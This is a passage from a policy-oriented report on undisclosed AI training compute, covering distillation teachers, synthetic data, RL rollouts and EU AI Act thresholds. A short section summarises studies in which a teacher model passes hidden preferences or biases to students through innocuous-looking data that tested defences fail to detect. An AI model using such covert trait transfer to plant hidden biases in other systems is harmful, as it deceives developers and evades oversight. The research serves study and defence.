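DeepSeek's figure of 5,000 GPU-hours for creating data is especially useful because developers rarely publish one. The finished set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. At 5% utilisation, a model of R1's size could write about 12 billion tokens in that many GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek kept. The difference is plausible because DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and discarded the wrong ones. It also reused some of the non-reasoning examples from V3's data.

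DeepSeek trained six smaller models on the same examples, starting from models by Alibaba and Meta with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It went through the data two or three times. At V3's utilisation, this would have taken roughly 5,500 to 8,300 GPU-hours for all six models, including 1,300 to 2,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Counting only the fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model would therefore include about 1% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to develop R1. It would also leave out the pre-training of V3 and of the Alibaba model that DeepSeek fine-tuned.

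The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments. DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, but did not report how many hours that work took.

### DeepSeek's later models

For DeepSeek's next major release, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost but doesn't give an amount. Later in the report, DeepSeek applies the 10% figure to reinforcement learning alone.

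DeepSeek says V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pre-training cost, but the size of that budget depends on what it means by pre-training. If it means the original 2,664,000 GPU hours for V3, post-training took more than 266,000 hours, nearly twice the total for R1 and over 50 times V3's own post-training. If it means only V3.2's continued pre-training on 944 billion tokens, which would take about 170,000 hours at V3's average speed, 10% is only 17,000 hours. The larger figure is much more plausible, because DeepSeek trained specialists in six fields with large-scale reinforcement learning and then trained the final model for thousands of steps.

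The specialists generated training data for the final model. Models trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek does not clearly say whether the 10% includes the specialists' training. If the figure leaves that training out, total post-training compute could have been several times larger.

A share of cost is also different from a share of FLOP. If pre-training ran at 35% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, a reinforcement learning stage that used 10% as many GPU-hours as pre-training would use only about 3% as many FLOP.

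This difference could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated pre-training compute is close to the EU AI Act's threshold. An additional 10% would put the total over the threshold, while an additional 3% would leave it just below. These figures are illustrative, because the ratio comes from V3.2 and V4 uses a different post-training method.

The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's. Its base version still scored higher than V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. DeepSeek credits a design that makes better use of its parameters, but direct compute alone can't separate the effect of the design from that of better data.

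### GPU-hours without tokens, and tokens without GPU-hours

Other open-weight developers publish different parts of the calculation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, collects many of these figures.

The figures for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, are the easiest to check. Its 70 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion training tokens imply 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For that total, the reported 6 million GPU-hours imply utilisation of about 30%, which is plausible, so the two disclosures support each other.

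For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the guide lists 2.1 million H100-hours but no token count. At 30% utilisation, those hours would provide 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, so that much compute would train it on about 75 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Utilisation was therefore probably much lower, or much of the time was spent generating rollouts, but we can't tell which from the total hours.

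The Chinese company MiniMax reported the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1 separately, at 258,048 H800-hours and $0.53 million. The hours equal exactly 512 GPUs for three weeks, so they probably describe how long the company reserved the cluster rather than how much each GPU worked. Before that stage, MiniMax continued pre-training the model, which has 46 billion active parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens. This took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.7 million GPU-hours at 35% utilisation. Reinforcement learning added roughly 16% to those hours, but less relative to all of M1's pre-training, because M1 started from an earlier MiniMax model.

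Some disclosures are too incomplete to estimate training compute. The guide lists 2,016 H800 GPUs for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 but not the training time or the number of tokens. The number of GPUs alone shows only how fast Baidu could have trained the model.

A developer can fully describe its own work and still cover only a small part of a model's training. For Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, which adapts Meta's Llama to Southeast Asian languages, the guide lists 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training and about 76,000 GPU-hours in total. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the continued pre-training took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. These figures exclude Meta's training of the original model, which took much more compute.

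### Models with larger teachers

Developers often disclose that they used a teacher model but don't publish the teacher's compute. According to Epoch AI, Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, as the teacher for the two smaller Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, was "codistilled", meaning it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. This can save compute, because the forward passes that train the teacher can also supply probabilities for the student.

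Google used distillation to pre-train Gemma models. Estimating the training compute of one of these models therefore requires the teacher's size and the amount of text the teacher processed, as well as the same figures for the student.

Alibaba reported a more specific figure for Qwen3-8B, in GPU-hours, but it covers only the last part of the model's training, after it had learned from a teacher model's written answers.

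Microsoft trained phi-4 on text generated by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and it also depends on how much text GPT-4o generated. By the usual rules of thumb for training and generation compute, a generator with ten times phi-4's active parameters would reach 25% after generating 7.5% as many tokens as phi-4 trained on, and one 50 times as large would reach it after 1.5%.

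The 25% does not include GPT-4o's training. Because OpenAI built GPT-4o as a product for many users, Microsoft could not have given the full compute behind phi-4 even with an exact count of the generated tokens.

### Generated tasks and environments

Models can also create problems that another model practises on. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had models generate entire training environments, including tools, tasks and guides for scoring answers. Epoch AI uses this example to argue that existing ways of counting FLOP do not neatly cover such work.

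DeepSeek describes a similar process in detail for DeepSeek-V3.2, which helps in judging how large this omission might be. A model collected data for an environment, wrote software tools, and proposed a task with a solution and a program to check it. It then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek had V3.2 attempt the tasks and kept those it solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

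Testing the tasks DeepSeek kept required about 442,000 attempts. If each attempt took 10,000 tokens, a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would have used about 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.01% of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek also generated 50,275 search tasks. Several models proposed answers to these tasks, and another model checked the answers repeatedly. Even if each search task took a million tokens, the total would be about 0.1% of V3's pre-training compute.

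These assumptions leave out rejected tasks, but the compute spent on those would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Generating tasks therefore probably adds little to a large model's total training compute, while training on them can add much more. The tasks were valuable because they were difficult. In a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 solved 12%, and the best closed models solved at most 62%.

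### How complete a disclosure can be

Olmo 3 is the most useful model for testing what full disclosure reveals, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training data and code as well as the weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (2025) argues against reducing a model's cost to a single dollar figure and reports how long each stage took. At $2 per H100-hour, the 32-billion-parameter model would have cost $2.75 million, which corresponds to 1.375 million H100-hours.

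Post-training took about nine days. The institute ran each stage several times with different settings, because there is less theory to guide reinforcement learning than there is for pre-training. It also tested intermediate versions repeatedly, and reasoning models are slow to answer test questions. The institute says that pre-training took most of the GPU-hours, but that post-training and these tests took a significant share. Other developers' figures for a final run often leave out repeated runs and tests like these.

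Pleias and its partners went further on synthetic data by publishing the GPU-hours spent on text they generated and then discarded. A developer that combined both approaches could account for nearly all of its own compute, but not for the compute used to train another company's model that wrote some of its data. If the developer publishes the data, outsiders can count the tokens, but they need the generating model's size to estimate the FLOP used to produce them.

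Casper and colleagues propose that developers give regulators an itemised report that includes a calculation for each activity and explains every estimate and exemption. Under their proposal, a developer that buys outputs from a closed model could estimate the compute from what it knows about the model and from market prices. This would make the remaining uncertainty visible, although prices include profit and can be a poor guide to compute.

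### Closed laboratories and company accounts

Closed laboratories tend to disclose only ratios, if they disclose anything. A chart xAI showed for Grok 4 suggests about equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training. This is the clearest public sign of how large reinforcement learning had become at a leading company by mid-2025, but the ratio cannot be converted into FLOP without knowing the compute used for one of the two stages. If the chart measures GPU-hours, reinforcement learning's share of FLOP would be smaller, because it uses GPUs less efficiently than pre-training does.

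Company accounts provide a check on reports about single models. MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu put this spending at $141 million for MiniMax from October 2024 to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai from July 2024 to June 2025. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

The $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning is about 0.4% of MiniMax's annual research compute. The larger figure includes experiments, unreleased models and other products, so both figures can be accurate. Denain and Wu estimate that one of those products, the video model Hailuo 02, probably cost $5 million to $51 million to train. The accounts do not show how much of the other spending contributed to any particular model. Z.ai's figure is also incomplete, because it covers computing services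 from other companies but not hardware that Z.ai owns.

Self-reported numbers are most reliable when a developer publishes two independent measures of the same work, such as tokens and GPU-hours, because outsiders can compare them and detect a serious mistake in either one. This comparison cannot reveal a teacher model or a discarded dataset that the developer never mentioned.

### Alleged distillation from other companies' models

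Some developers may also have trained on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. In 2026, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu report that this was more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. OpenAI has also alleged that rivals trained on its models' outputs. These are accusations by competitors, and most of the usage records that could support them are private.

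In 2025, responding to earlier suspicions about R1, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on training with rivals' outputs, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This statement leaves open whether the training data included any such outputs, and it predates Anthropic's allegations.

A model's behaviour is weak evidence that its developer deliberately trained it on another model's outputs. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this finding little weight, because the model could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web. A developer can thus train on another company's outputs unintentionally, and may not know how much of its data came from them.

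If Anthropic's number is correct, the exchanges would make a large fine-tuning dataset, with about 16 times as many examples as DeepSeek used for R1. Generating them would still take relatively little compute. If Claude had a trillion active parameters, a deliberately high guess, and wrote 5,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6% of the compute for MiniMax-M1's continued pre-training. An attribution rule that assigned much of Claude's own training compute to the student would add far more.

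Neither company could calculate the full total alone. Anthropic knows how much compute it used to train Claude and generate the answers, but not how many answers a rival kept or which models it trained on them. The rival would have that information but would not know Claude's size or training compute. A developer that denies the allegation would also have no reason to disclose any of this in its report.

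## What outsiders can recover from weights, benchmarks and databases

If a developer does not disclose a teacher model, nobody can calculate the missing compute from the student's weights. Each training step computes new weights from the old weights, a batch of text and settings such as the learning rate, regardless of how the developer obtained the text.

Suppose three developers start from the same initial weights and train on the same 0.5 trillion tokens in the same order. The first took the text from human writers. The second had a 400-billion-parameter model write it and kept every word. The third had that model write 100 drafts of each passage and kept one. If their hardware does the arithmetic in exactly the same way, all three end up with identical weights. But generating the text took no compute in the first case, 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the second and 4 × 10^25 in the third.

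The same argument applies to other indirect compute. A student model learns the same thing from teacher probabilities whether its developer calculated them for this run or reused a stored copy. A reinforcement learning run that discarded thousands of groups in which every answer got the same score can end with the same weights as a run that never generated them.

Different sources rarely produce identical text. A student model trained on a teacher's text picks up the teacher's habits of wording and sentence structure. These habits can help identify the source of the text, but the same source could have produced it with very different amounts of compute.

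Researchers have also tried to recover training text from weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) starts with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searches a collection of text for examples whose gradients point in the direction the weights moved. It replaces the missing intermediate versions of the model with artificial ones on a straight line between the two sets of weights. Even a perfect version of this method would recover only the text, which is the same for all three developers in the example.

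### Identifying a teacher from its student

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to pick a student model's teacher from a fixed list, using the outputs of students that had learned to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. Overlap in short word sequences was an unreliable guide to the teacher, but students did reproduce their teachers' characteristic patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

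Other methods compare how two models behave. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate each of the two models, then checks whether the imitations send the same kinds of prompt to similar experts. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied image models in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. They used the student's weights to generate artificial test images, then measured how closely the student's answers matched each candidate teacher's. They report accuracy gains of 59.6% and 71.2% over the best alternative methods on two image-classification datasets, and 20.0% for models that generate images from text.

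The most detailed evidence for language models comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused rivals of distillation. Their method needs an earlier version of the student, called the reference, and works in three steps:

1. Each candidate teacher answers the same set of public prompts.
2. The student and the reference each calculate how probable they find every answer. A model's loss on an answer is the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities, so a lower loss means that the model finds the answer more probable.
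3. The score for each answer is the reference's loss minus the student's loss. The teacher with the highest scores is the most likely source.

Subtracting the student's loss from the reference's matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. When the researchers used the student's probabilities alone, they identified the teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students.

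The researchers distilled each of three teachers into each of four small models, using two sets of prompts. This gave 24 students, and they kept the 19 that improved on their starting models. They added a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of the students. They also tested seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, with ten candidate teachers.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the teacher of the 19 students | All correct |
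| Name the teacher of the seven public models | All correct |
| The same, using R1's final answers without its reasoning | None correct |
| Name the teacher when it had followed unusual instructions | 50% correct, or 75% after showing the teachers examples of the student's answers |
| Decide whether any candidate was the teacher, for a new student of a familiar teacher | 63 of 76 correct |
| The same, for an unfamiliar teacher | 46 of 76 correct |

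Choosing the true teacher from a list that includes it is much easier than deciding whether it is on the list. In half of the 76 tests, the researchers had removed the true teacher from the list, so guessing would get about 38 right. The method did only slightly better than guessing when the teacher was unfamiliar. With a stricter statistical test, it detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out long reasoning.

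Because the method fails when the reasoning is missing, it is of limited use for investigating alleged distillation from closed models, whose developers often show users only a final answer or a summary of the reasoning. For OpenAI's o1, Rawat and colleagues found another clue in the model's unusual typographic characters, which its students learn to predict. Replacing those characters with plain codes raised the loss by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students of o1, after subtracting the effect on the reference. The largest increase among models not known to have learned from o1 was 0.037. The researchers consider this a cue that needs support from other evidence.

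They also applied the main method to models whose teachers are unknown. Among the candidate teachers for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, with an earlier preview of QwQ as the reference. The timing is consistent with this result, since R1 came out between the preview and the final version. For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another.

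Correctly identifying a student's teacher still doesn't show how much compute the teacher used to generate the training examples. When the researchers tested a student repeatedly during training, they could identify its teacher after only 32 examples. If each example had 2,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b, one of the teachers, could have written them all with about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, less than an H100 can perform in a second at peak speed. DeepSeek trained R1's official students on about 25,000 times as many examples, and the method works in both cases. The size of the score does little to distinguish the two cases, because it depends much more on the teacher than on the student.

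### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit traits that no reader would notice in its training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the remaining numbers often named the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite.

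The effect appears to depend on how the developer fine-tunes the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights, and its rank determines how many it adds. Preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when the researchers trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them, so this explanation is untested for those models.

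Transfer also depended on the surrounding text. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training, at a suitable rank, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples, the figure was only 12.9%. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

Some related effects seem to be less fragile. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dataset of concise answers passed a bias between models from different families. None of the defences tested reliably detected the bias in the data. In another experiment, a bias persisted after researchers paraphrased the text.

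These experiments fit the argument from identical text, because the signal is in the numbers or words themselves. The student would have acquired the same preference if a person had typed the same numbers. The experiments also show that an inherited trait is only weakly related to compute, since the teacher's preference for wolves came from a short instruction and required no training.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

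If a developer releases a model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning, anyone can count how many changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models this way in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning on written answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's weights, despite thousands of training steps.

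Counting changed weights requires care because computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that adjusts for each weight's size and found lower shares of unchanged weights in recent models, from 36% to 92%. The contrast with fine-tuning remained, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms it.

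| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 53.8% |
| The same model | Longer reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
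| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 91.7% |

Many weights seem unchanged only because of rounding. Developers usually run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small movements accumulate, but movements in opposite directions cancel out.

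*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this directly in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes updates that change nearly all the weights in 32-bit precision but leave about 99% of them unchanged in BF16. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights began to change.

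The backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token whether or not rounding then hides the result. A developer could double the learning rate and change many more weights with the same number of FLOP. Generating rollouts changes no weights, so comparing two checkpoints cannot show how many rollouts the model generated and discarded.

The share of weights that training changed can be a misleading guide to the compute used. Fine-tuning R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took roughly 10^20 FLOP and changed 97% of the student's weights. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning changed only 14% of its weights but may have taken up to 600 times as much compute. Part of that difference is due to model size, but even within one model the share of changed weights follows the type of training and the learning rate more closely than the compute. The two runs on the same 1.5-billion-parameter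 model suggest that longer reinforcement learning tends to change more weights, so an outsider who knew every other setting might be able to infer something about its length, though developers who publish all those settings usually publish the number of steps too.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training data, outsiders can estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. To check the method, it leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It also considers anything else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

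The curves are sigmoids, which are S-shaped. Scores start low, rise through the middle and flatten near the top. If x is the logarithm of compute to base 10, a simple sigmoid and its inverse are:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ s

Here m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and s determines how steeply the score rises.

In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with more variation between models. To match the GPQA Diamond slope, we can use a sigmoid with s = 0.48, which rises by about 12 points per tenfold increase near its middle.

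Suppose the curve reaches 50% at 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained without a teacher on 10^24 FLOP would score 38%. If a student trained with the same direct compute reaches 50% with a teacher's help, the curve gives an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train the student. Even a three-point gain multiplies the estimate by 1.8 near the middle of the curve, and by 6.5 between 90% and 93%, where the curve is much flatter.

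The inflated figure still estimates how much compute ordinary training would need to produce the same score. When distillation helps, the law of Busbridge and colleagues puts this amount between the student's own compute and the total for student and teacher. A benchmark-based estimate can therefore be a better guide to a distilled model's capability than the student's own compute, even though it is wrong as a count of either that compute or the total.

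The result also depends on which models are used to fit the curve. To estimate compute for leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. If many of the models behind a curve had teachers, a distilled model would look normal, and the estimate for a model trained without a teacher would be too low. Niklaus and colleagues found that synthetic text resembling the test questions can also raise scores, and an estimator would wrongly attribute the increase to additional compute.

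In Denain's data, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older models trained with similar amounts of compute. Denain attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. But GPT-4o wrote part of Phi-4's training text, which may explain some of Phi-4's advantage.

### What Epoch AI's database counts

Epoch AI's compute figure for a model includes its pre-training and the training of any earlier model whose weights the developer reused. If the developer describes a later stage as fine-tuning, or clearly starts it from an existing model, Epoch AI records that compute in a separate column. In its essay with Google DeepMind writers, Epoch AI describes its estimates more simply, as the unweighted sum of pre-training and post-training compute. Anyone using the database must therefore check which column includes a model's reinforcement learning.

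These rules treat inherited weights and inherited text differently. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, the student benefited from both Qwen and R1. The database rule counts the compute Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen, because the student started from Qwen's weights. It leaves out the compute used to train R1 and generate the answers, because R1 contributed only text. The rule is easy to apply because developers usually name the base model, but it has little to do with how much each earlier model contributed to the student's abilities.

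Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. It labels each estimate with one of three confidence levels, each with a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Label | Range | Range for an estimate of 10^24 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 | Reported directly, or estimated with few assumptions |
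| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^23 to 10^25 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as numerical precision |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^25 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

The label describes the least certain of three values: training compute, number of parameters and size of the training dataset. GPT-4 is labelled speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

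These ranges cover only errors in the compute that the database tries to count. The hypothetical 8-billion-parameter student in the worked example could get the "confident" label if its developer reported everything about its own training, even though including the compute for running the teacher and generating rollouts would raise its total about 28-fold. For phi-4, including the compute for writing the synthetic text would raise the total by well under a factor of three.

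When researchers average compute estimates across many models, ordinary errors partly cancel because some estimates are too high and others too low. Omissions don't cancel this way, because leaving out a teacher's compute always makes the total too small.

### How missing compute affects estimates of progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If they leave out the compute used for a newer model's teacher, some of the apparent progress is only a shift from direct to indirect compute.

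Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a recent estimate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, assuming that models in the same generation were trained with the same method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

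If the count omits half of a model's compute, F in this equation is half its true value and b is too large by k × ln 2, or 0.12. At the estimated rate, that makes the model's training method look almost five months more advanced than it is. Omitting nine-tenths makes it look about 16 months more advanced.

The estimated rate of progress is wrong only if the omitted share changes over time:

measured yearly gain = true yearly gain × (total ÷ direct this year) ÷ (total ÷ direct last year)

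Leaving out indirect compute probably makes progress look faster than it is, because developers have come to rely more on teachers and synthetic data. If indirect compute equaled direct compute for every model in both years, the omission would not change the measured gain. But if models used no indirect compute last year and as much indirect as direct compute this year, a measured sixfold gain would really be threefold. If indirect compute rose from zero to only a quarter of direct compute, the true gain would be 4.8-fold.

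Ho and colleagues explain that distillation and large amounts of synthetic data can distort the relation between capability and the compute of the final training run. They partly correct for this by removing distilled models from their data, but they can remove only the ones they know about. They make no comparable adjustment for synthetic data. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to make one reliably.

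Distillation within a model family could also bias the estimate by making k too small. If a developer distils its smaller models from the largest, they perform better than their direct compute would suggest, which flattens the line relating capability to compute. The researchers would then attribute too little of the later improvement to compute and too much to better methods. Llama 3.1 had the lowest k, 0.12, which implies that the compute needed falls about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the first Llama models and fourfold for Llama 2. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but do not know what caused it. As far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

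A second version of their estimate may be more vulnerable to undisclosed compute. It follows the models with the highest b, meaning the greatest capability for their recorded compute, rather than the most capable models, and gives a ninefold gain a year. A model with an undisclosed teacher has an inflated b because its recorded compute leaves out the teacher's, so this selection would tend to pick such models.

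The size of the error is hard to judge because the estimates are uncertain. Estimates based on the three Llama generations range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, a wider range than most plausible corrections for missing compute. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but they lack the data to test this.

Using compute estimates derived from benchmark scores to study how scores depend on compute would be circular. Epoch AI advises users to exclude these estimates from such studies, and its database has a field that identifies them.

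Some of the apparent gain from distillation is a real saving for a developer, who can use an existing good teacher to reach the same capability with less new compute. That matters for predicting how quickly competitors will catch up, but it does not mean that the industry needs less compute to reach that capability for the first time.

### Research compute that no model's figure includes

Even a complete count of teachers and synthetic data would leave out experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu's estimates of spending shares imply that for every dollar spent on the final training runs of released models, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, MiniMax about $3.40 and Z.ai about $7.10.

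Denain and Wu calculated the final-run shares for the two Chinese companies by comparing a year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later, because a company pays for the research before a model comes out. They converted FLOP into dollars with 50,000 random combinations of plausible prices and utilisation rates. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once. Summing the totals in a database of individual models would count it twice, because both entries include it.

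The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share of spending on final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% estimate is probably too low, because Denain and Wu subtracted the cost of training Hailuo but could not subtract the cost of the research behind it.

Final training runs would account for larger shares if measured in FLOP rather than spending, because experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently. If OpenAI's other research work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 17.5% of research FLOP, compared with 9.6% of spending.

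This spending can also include indirect compute. If a company trains a large teacher model only for internal use, the teacher's entire training compute is part of research spending but is not listed under any released model.

Denain and Wu consider whether companies that follow the leaders can skip much of this research. These companies can learn which methods work from publications and rumours, or train on the outputs of leading models. If they skip the research, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

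## Which compute laws and industry standards count

Regulators can demand records that outsiders never see, but they first have to tell developers which compute to count. The European Union has published detailed instructions that include some of the compute other models use but exclude the training of a distillation teacher, which can be the largest item. The main American laws use a higher threshold and define the count in much less detail.

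### Article 51 and recital 111

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51(1), a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" (those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models) or if the European Commission designates it as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

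Article 51 doesn't define cumulative compute, but Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Legislators therefore meant to count at least some indirect compute, such as synthetic data generation, but they didn't mention teacher models, reinforcement learning rollouts or reward models.

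The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in many of the Act's details. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts compute differently takes a legal risk.

### The consultation draft

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published a first version in April 2025, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It included training itself, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, as well as activities that feed directly into training, such as generating synthetic data. It left out research, prototypes, small test runs, the search for good training settings, and software that improves a finished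 model's performance in use.

The draft made no exception for synthetic data that anyone can download. The AI Office recognised that a developer might not know how much compute another company had used to generate a dataset, or how many outputs that company had rejected. It therefore allowed reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method. The draft did not mention distillation.

The AI Office also assumed that pre-training still took the vast majority of compute. It asked developers to estimate only pre-training compute before the main run, and to monitor the rest as they went along. In the final version, the Commission asks for an estimate of the cumulative total before that run. This suits recent models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 better, because post-training takes a larger share of their compute.

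### Two definitions of training compute

The final Guidelines use training compute for three purposes, with two definitions.

| Threshold | Purpose | Compute to count |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Indicates that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text | Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters |
| 10^25 FLOP | Creates the presumption of high-impact capabilities | Cumulative compute |
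| One-third of the original model's training compute | Indicates that a company modifying someone else's model has taken on a developer's duties | Cumulative compute for a model with systemic risk, otherwise only compute that directly contributes to updates |

The 10^23 test uses a definition close to what this report calls direct compute. The Commission based that threshold on eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and estimated compute only from each model's own training. It counted repeated passes over the same data, so for one model that had trained 164 times on 61 billion tokens, it used a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

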